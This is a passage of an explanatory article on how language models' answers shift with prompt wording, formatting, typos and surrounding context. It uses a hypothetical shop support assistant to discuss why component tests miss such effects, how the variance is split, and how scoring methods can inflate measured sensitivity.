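# Prompt and context sensitivity of language models, and the limits of testing components in isolation

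## What a language-model system reads, and what a component test assumes

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Companies build products such as chat assistants, coding tools and search engines around these models. In these products the model is one of several parts, and much of the text it reads comes from the other parts rather than from the user.

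Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's outputs or scores vary when the prompt changes but the task and its correct answer stay the same. Context sensitivity is broader and covers how they vary when the material around the prompt changes. Both matter for testing because engineers usually check software part by part, and a part that contains a language model may answer differently when it runs inside the full system.

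### One request to a support assistant

For example, an online kitchen-appliance shop might run a customer-support assistant with four parts. A retriever searches the shop's help pages and returns the passages closest to the customer's question. A prompt template, a text with blanks, combines those passages with the question. The model writes an answer. An output parser, which is ordinary code, splits the answer into a reply for the customer and an action for the shop's own systems, such as "start a return" or "pass to a human". The software around the model is called the harness. It assembles what the model reads, runs any tools the model calls, and passes on the output.

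A customer asks whether she can send back a blender she has opened. Before the model produces a word of its answer, it reads the following, in this order:

1. Tool definitions: the name, description and parameters of each tool, here a single one that looks up orders.
2. The system prompt, meaning the shop's standing instructions on tone, on refunds and on the format that the parser expects.
3. The message history: what the customer and the assistant wrote earlier, with any tool calls and their results.
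4. The retrieved passages, which the template pastes into the newest message.
5. The customer's question.

The sequence of tools, system prompt and messages comes from *Prompt caching*, a page of developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The shop decides where to put the retrieved passages. The *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) from ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, explains that fetching documents and adding them to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation and leaves the model itself unchanged. If the model calls the order lookup, the harness appends the result to the sequence and sends the whole sequence again.

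The five items together make up the context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. The prompt is only the instructions and the question for one task, though plenty of documentation uses "prompt" for the entire context.

The shop's developers do not write, or even see, all of this text. Turning web search or citations on or off changes the system prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation, and the settings for the model's reasoning also enter the text that the model reads. A developer can therefore change the context by changing a setting in a configuration file, without editing the template.

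### Tests of parts and tests of wholes

Software engineers named the levels of testing long before language models existed. In ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), component testing (also called unit testing) examines components in isolation, component integration testing examines the interfaces and interactions between them, and system testing examines the whole system's behaviour, often on end-to-end tasks.

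In the shop's system, a component test of the parser feeds it hand-written answers and checks that it extracts the right action. A component test of the retriever checks that a question about opened goods brings up the returns page. To test the model as a component, the developers give it a fixed question and fixed passages and look at the answer, with the other parts absent or replaced by fixed stand-ins. An integration test might join the real retriever to the real template and check that the passages arrive whole. An end-to-end test gives the whole system the customer's question, then checks the reply and whether the return has started.

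These levels don't suit all the parts equally well. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a language-model application into three layers: a shell of ordinary code (interfaces, parsers, retries), an orchestration layer that composes the prompt, and the model at the core. Ordinary unit tests still work in the shell, but comparing output exactly with an expected answer fails at the core, where many different sentences can be correct. Ma and colleagues add that many faults arise between layers. In their example, a formatting error in the shell leads the orchestration layer to build a wrong prompt, and the model then gives a wrong answer even though it hasn't changed.

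Developers seem to test what is easy to test. In *Testing the Untestable*, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 reports by students who had built 21 applications around language models. Most relied on trying the system by hand. Some wrote automated unit tests for parsers and backend code, and fewer wrote automated integration tests. These were undergraduates on one course, so the study is weak evidence about professional teams, but the order is what you would expect given the effort each kind of test takes.

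### The isolation assumption

If the model-plus-template passes its component test, the developers still have to assume that its behaviour depends only on its declared inputs before they can conclude anything about the assembled assistant. Let x be the declared inputs, c everything else in the running product, and c₀ the stand-in surroundings during the test. The developers observe f(x, c₀) in the test, but the product will run f(x, c). The isolation assumption is that f(x, c) = f(x, c₀) for every c that the product will ever produce.

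This is close to true for the parser, which returns the same action for the same string whatever the retriever did beforehand. For the model, the developers have declared a question and some passages as x, and c contains the tool definitions, the system prompt and the conversation so far. The model processes x and c together. These models are transformers, in which any token can attend to any other across the whole context, as Anthropic's engineers point out, and nothing in the architecture separates the text for one task from the text for another.

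Developers can make the isolation assumption hold again, apart from randomness in the sampling, by declaring the entire context as the input. But the test then covers only one exact context, which may never recur because each customer has a different history and different passages. A more general result would still rest on the original isolation assumption.

The weak spot is easiest to see when one line is added to the system prompt. The shop's chat window is small, so someone adds "Keep replies under 60 words." The line is meant for layout, but the model also reads it when it determines whether an opened blender qualifies for a refund, when it calls the order lookup, and when it writes the action for the parser.

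Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested whether harmless-looking additions of this sort make models less likely to solve a problem. They took mathematics, coding and question-answering problems that a model had already solved, and derived five constraints from each successful answer, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then added the constraints to the problem and ran the model again. Although the model's first answer had already met these constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 21 models and by now several versions old, solved only 91.4% of the problems it had solved before. GLM-Z1-32B, a mid-sized model, solved only 38.2% of the coding problems it had previously solved.

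Those figures overstate the effect somewhat. The experiment included only solved problems, so every score started at 100% and any disturbance could only lower it. A fairer baseline is a control that Qi and colleagues ran on the mathematics problems with six models, in which they reworded each problem to the same length as the constrained version but added no constraints. The models scored between 92.6% and 97.9% in this control, against 86.5% to 91.3% with constraints. The constraints themselves therefore account for a drop of roughly 3 to 8 points, which is smaller than the original figures suggest but still large enough to matter in a product.

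When Qi and colleagues required up to 16 particular keywords in the answer, models complied more than 94% of the time on average, while success on the underlying mathematics averaged 84%. A developer who adds a line and then checks only whether the model obeys it will see a pass and miss the damage to the other task. Qi and colleagues put their constraints next to the problem rather than in a system prompt, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a product case in which a system-prompt line meant to shorten replies lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%, after weeks of internal testing had shown no regression.

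*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 requirements across three tasks. It found that models often satisfy unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and that putting every requirement into a single prompt lowered performance.

### Why an answer changes

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer caused by rewording a request without changing its meaning. For example, the customer writes "return" instead of "send back", and the assistant reverses its decision. An answer may also differ from yesterday's for two other reasons. The model may have sampled different tokens from the same probabilities, which is run-to-run variation and can happen with identical input. Or the request itself may have changed. If the customer now mentions that the blender arrived broken, the assistant should answer differently, and a test that counts this as instability is wrong.

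Testers need a rule for telling a reworded request from one whose meaning has changed. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, count a change as meaning-preserving when it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. They checked samples of their altered questions with a model judge (a language model that grades text) and, for the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words, with three human experts; 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter rule that also requires variants to share the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The stricter rule looks better for the shop, because a format change can break the parser even when the refund decision stays the same. Both rules fit questions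 with one right answer more easily than they fit free text, where an angrier wording of the same question may properly call for a gentler reply even though it doesn't change the refund decision.

Some requests also don't specify what counts as an answer. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compared bare prompts, which did not list the permitted labels, with full instructions that did. The full instructions gave higher scores and less variance. Part of the variation in outputs from bare prompts comes from the unclear request rather than the model.

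With the right data, arithmetic can separate run-to-run variation from prompt sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues mark each answer 1 or 0 and split the total variance of the marks into item variance and prompt variance. Item variance is how much the average mark differs between questions. Prompt variance is how much the marks differ among wordings of the same question, averaged over questions. Suppose the shop tries two questions in four wordings each, and the assistant gets the first right every time and the second right twice. Six of the eight marks are 1, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The item variance is 0.0625 and the prompt variance is 0.125, so wording appears to account for two thirds of the total.

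But the assistant might get the second question right half the time whatever the wording, and the eight marks could then look exactly the same. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so they treat their prompt term as an upper bound on the effect of wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise and the effect of wording separately. It runs one wording with ten random seeds to measure the noise, then runs 30 wordings at temperature 0, where the model takes its most probable token, and compares the two standard deviations.

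The share of variance due to wording also depends on the measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of outputs but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Repeated sampling from the same model explained 11% and 34%, respectively.

### "Changing anything changes everything"

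The worry about considering components in isolation is older than large language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, described a problem it called entanglement. If a model makes predictions from input signals x₁ to xₙ and the distribution of x₁ shifts, the weights learned for all the other signals may shift too. Adding or removing a signal has similar effects. The paper named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extended it to learning settings, sampling methods, thresholds and data selection.

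They also described how improving one component can make a system worse. When several models vote, the combination works partly because their errors fall in different places. Improving one model can lower overall accuracy if its remaining errors coincide with the others'. Similarly, when a model has learned to compensate for another's miscalibrated output, a silent correction to that output causes errors downstream.

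The mechanism described in 2015 was training, in which changed inputs led the model to learn different weights. The shop's assistant has fixed weights, and a change acts through the context when it answers. The maxim therefore carries over by analogy, and is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. Many edits to a system prompt probably have no detectable effect, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones.

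### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about how sensitive current models are. Romanou and colleagues, who tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, attribute up to half of a model's performance variance to prompt changes that preserve meaning. Anthropic's engineers think the exact formatting of prompts is probably becoming less important as models improve. Others suspect the measurements are misleading, since a vague prompt or a rigid scoring rule can make a consistent model look erratic. Researchers who accept the effect have no settled explanation for it; *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) calls its mechanism "poorly understood".

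A separate dispute is over why performance tends to fall as the input grows, an effect known as context rot. The cause could be length itself or competing content, which longer inputs usually contain more of. Competing content is text that resembles or contradicts what the task needs, such as last year's returns policy next to this year's. The shop should shorten its contexts if length is the cause, but if competing content is the cause, a short context that includes the wrong passage will also fail. The same question applies to the code that surrounds a task in coding tools.

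Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* that tests of a model under controlled inputs can inform the evaluation of an agent built on it (a system in which the model acts through tools over many steps) but "cannot establish how every agent using it will behave". The paper is a research agenda and offers no measurements to support this claim. Few people would dispute the claim as stated, but they disagree about how much a passed component test, perhaps one with a scripted stand-in for the model, should raise confidence that the customer with the blender will get the right answer.

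## The view that models are sensitive to wording and layout

The argument for taking prompt sensitivity seriously starts with how a model picks its next token. The model gives every possible token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the two scores. Suppose the kitchen shop's assistant is about to begin its reply about the opened blender, and "Yes" scores 0.1 higher than "Sorry". "Yes" then has a probability of 52.5% and "Sorry" 47.5%. If the customer writes "return" instead of "send back", the model computes with slightly different numbers from that word onwards, and the final scores change slightly too. If the gap shifts by 0.2 in favour of "Sorry", then "Sorry" leads by 0.1 and the two probabilities swap.

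If the harness always picks the most probable token, the reply now opens with "Sorry" every time. If it samples, the refusal rate rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%, and customers were already getting inconsistent answers before the wording changed.

One token can determine the whole reply because the model generates each token from the text before it, including its own output. After "Sorry", the most likely continuation is a reason for refusing, followed by an action for the parser that matches the refusal. The model may correct itself a sentence later, but by then the refusal is part of the text it is continuing.

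The same shift has very little effect when the gap is wide. With a gap of 3, a shift of 0.2 against the leading token lowers its probability from 95.3% to 94.3%. So answer changes should be concentrated in questions where the gap is small, and two models whose scores shift by the same amount can differ a lot in how often their answers change.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles does not lay eggs. The model chose dogs when the template introduced the options with "Answers:" and ended with "Answer:", but chose chickens when those two words were in capitals.

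### What typos do

A misspelling changes the input more than it seems to. "Explains" may be a single token in the model's vocabulary, but "expkains" breaks into several rare fragments. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten and compared typos with fillers such as "um". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with wrong-key typos and 56.9% with swapped letters. Fillers also lengthen the prompt, so length can't explain the loss from typos.

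The splitting of words into smaller pieces doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. When Zhu and colleagues imitated the character confusions of text scanners, words split into even more pieces than they did with swapped letters. Yet Llama-3.3-70B still solved 91% of the problems, compared with 95% on clean text and 79% with swapped letters. They suspect that the pieces produced by scanner errors appeared often in the model's training data.

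Some of these losses occur because a typo changes the problem, which isn't prompt sensitivity. Among GSM8K problems that models had solved in clean form, swapping characters made 77% of the answers wrong when a swap hit a number and 33% when it didn't. A swap that turns 14 into 41 produces a different problem, and a model that solves the new problem correctly gets no credit. Romanou and colleagues avoided this in *Brittlebench* by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

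### Two accounts of what happens inside the model

The two-token example takes the shift in scores as given. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, by Liu and Chu, asks why the shift isn't close to zero when two prompts mean the same thing. Let h₀ and h₁ be the model's internal states (long lists of numbers) for the two wordings at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability of the correct next token y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives

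log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

The gradient ∇ records how steeply the log probability changes as each number in the state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

or steepness times distance. If a model mapped all wordings of a question to the same internal state, the distance would be zero and the wording couldn't matter.

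Liu and Chu trained an image classifier and found that its representations of images from the same class moved closer together through most of its layers. Language models did the opposite. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the representations of two wordings of a question grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product of the gradient and the distance still rose.

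However, a large upper bound only means that a large change is possible. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only over short distances, and 70 is arguably not short. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. Their better evidence comes from an intervention in which they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and the measured sensitivity fell. This shows that the difference in internal states matters, though some drop was to be expected because the later layers had less information to distinguish the two wordings. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in the large models behind commercial products.

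Qin and colleagues look for the instability in combinations of words. They hide words from the model in every possible combination and record the score v each time, where v is the log-odds of the correct answer. In "He is a green hand", the joint effect of "green" and "hand" is

I = v(both) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither),

which is what the pair contributes beyond its separate words, in this case the idiomatic sense of "beginner". Larger sets of words follow the same alternating pattern, and all the effects together add up exactly to the model's score.

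In the question about eggs, putting the template in capitals barely changed the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs", from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across many such pairs of templates, about half of the important effects reversed their sign when the answer changed. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them reversed, more than doubled or shrank by more than half. If that is right, a test that only compares answers can pass even though the underlying scores have changed a good deal, and another small edit may then change the answer.

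I-values for large sets are somewhat suspect, though. Calculating the effect of four words involves adding and subtracting 16 scores, so small changes in the scores can add up to a large relative change in the result. That may partly explain why the effects of large sets looked the least stable. The exact sum also holds arithmetically for any function of the words, so it doesn't show that the model reasons in these units. Testers would most like to know which edit will change which answer, and neither account can yet predict that.

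### How far scores move

The best-known measurements come from older models. Sadrieh (2026) reviews them in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training against prompt sensitivity. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) changed only formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats on LLaMA-2-13B. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran 20 models on 39 tasks, with 6.5 million instances, in *State of What Art?* and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best.

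The 76-point figure is a maximum from a 2023 model, and newer models seem less sensitive. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied the same kinds of formatting and measured the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst formats. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the gap still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

Romanou and colleagues cast the net wider. In *Brittlebench* they made 15 kinds of change, in four groups:

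- Word-level changes: typos, deleted function words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added text: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrase: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewording.

They ran eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points accuracy dropped under the most damaging change in each group.

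| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
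| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

The last column is an average of worst cases, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. Averaged over all 15 changes, the published drops are about 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.1 for GPT-5 and 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure, the small Llama model is much less of an outlier. Most of its drop came from two changes, quotation marks and personas, while paraphrases slightly raised its score.

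Paraphrasing did little harm to any model's performance except GPT-5's. This is mildly encouraging for the shop, whose customers will phrase the same question in many ways. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a model's rewording may be tidier and easier to read than the original. The typos, however, were harsher than most real ones, because each word had a 50% chance of being selected.

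Some of the drops are also too large to be a loss of knowledge. In a version of the test with worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below what guessing would score. The model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read, which is the usual objection to this kind of measurement.

Models failed differently on open-ended tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the broken words into its code. It would write a variable as "numbe r", and the program wouldn't run even though the logic was right. The shop's parser would also fail if the assistant copied a customer's typo into an order number.

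#### Rankings and combined changes

A single change altered the order of the models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and counts any swap, including one between neighbours such as the two 70B Llama models, whose average scores were less than two points apart. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, better measures how much the order changed. It was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. This is a concern for someone choosing between two similar models based on one prompt, but probably not for someone choosing between the best and the worst.

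Real inputs often contain several oddities at once. Romanou and colleagues applied changes in pairs and saw accuracy fall by up to about 45%, far more than under any single change. The order of the two changes also mattered. They tested pairs only on Qwen 3 8B, using the general-knowledge test MMLU, and that model was unusually bad at handling padding. The result is a good reason to test combinations, but other models may not show drops of the same size.

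#### Reasoning step by step

Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced the effect of typos on Claude Opus 4.5. Reasoning raised accuracy overall, but three word-level changes still lowered it by 2.38 points with reasoning, compared with 2.79 without. A model judge also rated the reasoning slightly lower when the question contained errors, and answers were wrong more often when the reasoning was worse, so the typos seem to affect the reasoning too.

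### Splitting the variance into difficulty and wording

The drop in average accuracy can understate a model's instability, because answers that flip from right to wrong may cancel out answers that flip the other way. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example, though it tested added distractors rather than rewording. The distractors turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so the overall score hardly moved.

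The *Brittlebench* split into item and prompt variance, familiar from the earlier two-question example, catches flips in both directions. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly under wording j, and 0 otherwise. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which it gets question i right, and p̄ the average of the pᵢ. Because every mark is 0 or 1, the total variance is p̄(1 − p̄), and the variance among the wordings of question i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance between questions is the average of (pᵢ − p̄)². Adding the last two, averaged over questions, gives

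mean(pᵢ − pᵢ²) + mean(pᵢ²) − p̄² = p̄ − p̄² = p̄(1 − p̄),

so the two parts always add up to the total. This is the law of total variance, applied to right and wrong answers:

Var(Y) = Var over questions of E[Y | question] + mean over questions of Var(Y | question).

Suppose the shop tries four questions in four wordings each, and the assistant's shares of correct answers on the four questions are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The squared distances from the average are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.25, and their mean, 0.15625, is the part due to the difficulty of the questions. The variances within each question are 0, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0, and their mean, 0.09375, is the part due to wording. Romanou and colleagues call the share of the total variance due to wording the brittleness score, which here is 0.09375 / 0.25 = 37.5%. For a model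 tested on several benchmarks, they add up the wording parts and the totals separately before dividing.

By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are shares of the variance, not the share of answers that change. Suppose a model gets 98 questions out of 100 right in every wording, and the other two right in half the wordings. Its accuracy is 99% and its total variance is 0.0099. Wording contributes 0.005 of that, so the brittleness score is just over 50%. A strong model on an easy benchmark can therefore look brittle because it has few consistent failures. Wording also accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues suspect that many models have reached a similar level on these tests, which leaves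 robustness to wording as the main difference between them. The score also depends on the set of changes, since harsher changes would raise it for every model.

The full formula also has a third term for run-to-run variation. Single runs don't separate this variation from the wording term, so the published wording share is an upper bound.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives some idea of how much of that share would remain after accounting for sampling noise. It tested four models, all small or fairly old, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and five samples per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings disagreed about correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers rarely differed in correctness. For Qwen 3 8B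 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers disagreed 17.2% of the time when the wordings differed and 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same. Wording therefore has an effect, but more than a third of the disagreement between wordings would have appeared without any change in wording. The samples were drawn at temperature 0.7, and the noise should be smaller near temperature 0, where Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5.

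### Whether capable models escape the problem

There is decent evidence that sensitivity shrinks as models improve, which partly supports the common reply that it is a weakness of small models and will go away. When Qin and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models, larger models in a series had more stable effects than smaller ones, and models tuned to follow instructions were more stable than the raw versions. Including a single worked example in the prompt also helped a lot. But these improvements mostly steadied the effects of small sets of words, which were already fairly steady, and hardly steadied the effects of large sets.

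Other results follow model size less closely. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which performance varied slightly more across prompts for the 70B version of Llama-2-chat than for the 7B version, even though average performance was higher. In *Brittlebench*, Qwen 3 8B did worse than Qwen 3 4B, and GPT-5 lost more than the much smaller Qwen 3 32B. Claude Opus 4.5 was the steadiest of the eight models, but its score fell 6.5 points under the worst word-level change.

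Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and regard its scores as a lower bound, so more reasoning might have helped. But when Zhu and colleagues tested the later GPT-5.4, wrong-key typos lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 with reasoning set to high, although the two settings scored almost the same on clean text. They used 100 questions per benchmark, and the altered numbers described above affect part of the test, so I wouldn't conclude that reasoning makes the model more sensitive to typos.

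 It does mean that nobody can assume a reasoning model will read past a typo.

The kind of rewording may matter more than the amount of text it changes. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses logic problems about which objects are in front of or behind others. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting them lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. But turning "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A" can add a step to the reasoning, so part of this loss may come from a harder problem rather than from sensitivity to wording.

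Fewer tests cover models released later in 2026, and their results conflict. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent for an alien planet, using six wordings of the request. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 3.80 and 6.57 depending on the wording, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.13 and 5.07. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the original wording, but lower when the request was for a being that had "evolved" on the planet. Each average comes from only ten responses, and "evolved" could reasonably call for a different kind of answer, so these results are weak evidence of sensitivity in the strict sense, though better evidence that one wording is too few for ranking models on creative work.

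*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) offers evidence against this view. A model rewrote 285 questions about difficult decisions, and two other models checked each rewrite and discarded any that failed a criterion. On the 262 that passed, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in the behaviour under study. This check of meaning was more careful than most, and much sensitivity may disappear once bad paraphrases are removed. However, the study measured a rate across all the questions, which can stay level while individual answers change in both directions.

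In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on scientific problems spread over several turns. They found that models with higher accuracy on the original problems could lose more accuracy when the problems were changed. Most of the changes were to content, such as adding a false premise, so the finding bears only indirectly on wording. Still, it fits the rest of the evidence, in which better models tend to be steadier but a high score doesn't guarantee steadiness.

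### Training against sensitivity

Training models on many phrasings of the same task has so far done little to make them less sensitive to wording, although it would be the obvious remedy if they had learned each phrasing separately. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on examples in varied formats and compared them with ordinary prompting that included two worked examples. Fine-tuning raised accuracy considerably, but it reliably reduced the spread in accuracy between formats for only one model. The spread showed no clear difference for six models and grew for one.

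Sadrieh suggests that models are sensitive to wording because different phrasings of one training example can push the same parameter in opposite directions. Training adjusts each parameter in the direction that a gradient indicates, and the gradients from different phrasings conflicted for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients, as standard training does, cancelled out about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh's remedy, which borrows from methods for merging separately trained models, finds the direction that most phrasings give for each parameter and averages only the gradients that agree with it. One version first drops the smallest gradients, and another drops gradients at random and scales up the rest.

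On models where training could adjust every parameter, this nearly halved the variance between phrasings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. Methods that penalized inconsistent outputs, or pulled the internal states of different phrasings together, didn't reliably reduce the variance. The second failure is some evidence against Liu and Chu's account, which suggests that bringing the states closer should help. But Sadrieh found that the method had mostly aligned examples with the same label instead of prompts with the same meaning, so it may not have been a fair test of that account. The thesis covers four models from two families, and whether commercial laboratories use anything similar isn't public.

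Sadrieh also found that no single template was best or worst across all examples. The interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example. Picking the template with the best average score therefore won't settle the shop's borderline refund cases, since a different template would get some of them right and others wrong.

Developers who can't retrain a model can correct its outputs. Batch calibration subtracts the model's average bias towards each label, and in the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues it reduced the spread for six of the eight models while raising accuracy. The method assumes that the labels are about equally common. If nine in ten of the shop's customers qualify for a refund, calibration would push the assistant towards refusing people who should get one, and in the researchers' tests calibration's performance fell most when one label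 was that dominant. Calibration also needs the model's probabilities. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers instead asked the same question in several formats and took a majority vote, which reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases. This takes several model calls per answer.

Clearer instructions may help too. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 11 versions of each of 12,000 instructions and found that instructions with higher average scores also varied less. This correlation is partly to be expected, because one bad version both lowers the average and raises the variation, and some of the versions added ambiguity or irrelevant text. It is more persuasive that variation on coding tasks fell by 40.7% when they rewrote vague requests with specific terms and explicit steps, such as "validate function parameters" in place of "check the inputs".

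Correcting typos in a message before a model answers it can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the task. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B correct the typos in its input. On mathematics problems with typos caused by hitting the wrong key, this recovered half of the lost accuracy. On questions about a passage of text, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model had rewritten parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

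## The view that much measured sensitivity comes from scoring

Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance on questions padded with quotation marks, most likely because the scoring program could no longer find its answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that failures of this kind account for much of the reported sensitivity. Developers train chat models on instructions in many phrasings, so it would be odd if a new phrasing regularly hurt their performance. Hua and colleagues think that the models mostly give the same answer in different words, and that common scoring methods fail to recognise it.

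### How scoring can reject a correct answer

In answer-likelihood scoring, a program gives the model a multiple-choice question, reads off the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, and records the most probable option as the model's choice. The model never writes an answer. This method takes little compute and always yields a choice.

Scoring by the most probable option letter can go wrong when the model would write something else first. Suppose the kitchen shop tests its model on the opened blender with the options (A) refuse, (B) offer store credit and (C) refund. One of Hua and colleagues' templates requests a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model following it puts nearly all its probability on the word "I", leaving little for the letters, say 0.3% for A and 0.1% for C. The program records A, although the model would have gone on to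 write "I have chosen option C". A may lead C only because "A" is also a common first word in English. With a template that ends in "Answer:", the letter comes first and the program records C. The recorded answer changes with the template, even though the model would have written C both times.

Some researchers score the full text of each option instead of its letter. Longer options have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so the program averages over the tokens. For an option made of tokens t₁ to t_L, it computes the perplexity,

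exp(−(1/L) × Σ log p(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ)),

and picks the option with the lowest value. This avoids the trouble with letters, but it still measures the probability of text that the experimenters wrote, which may not be how the model would have put it.

In rigid answer matching, the model writes an answer and a fixed rule compares it with a reference answer. A program that searches for "Answer: C" gives no credit for "The third option is right". Other rules give partial credit. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about novels and film scripts, Hua and colleagues used a word-overlap score called F1. It combines precision P (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall R (the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer) as 2PR/(P + R). If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one word out of two matches in each direction,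 so P, R and F1 are all 0.5. This correct answer gets half marks, but it would get full marks under a template that happened to make the model write digits.

### Replacing the rules with a model judge

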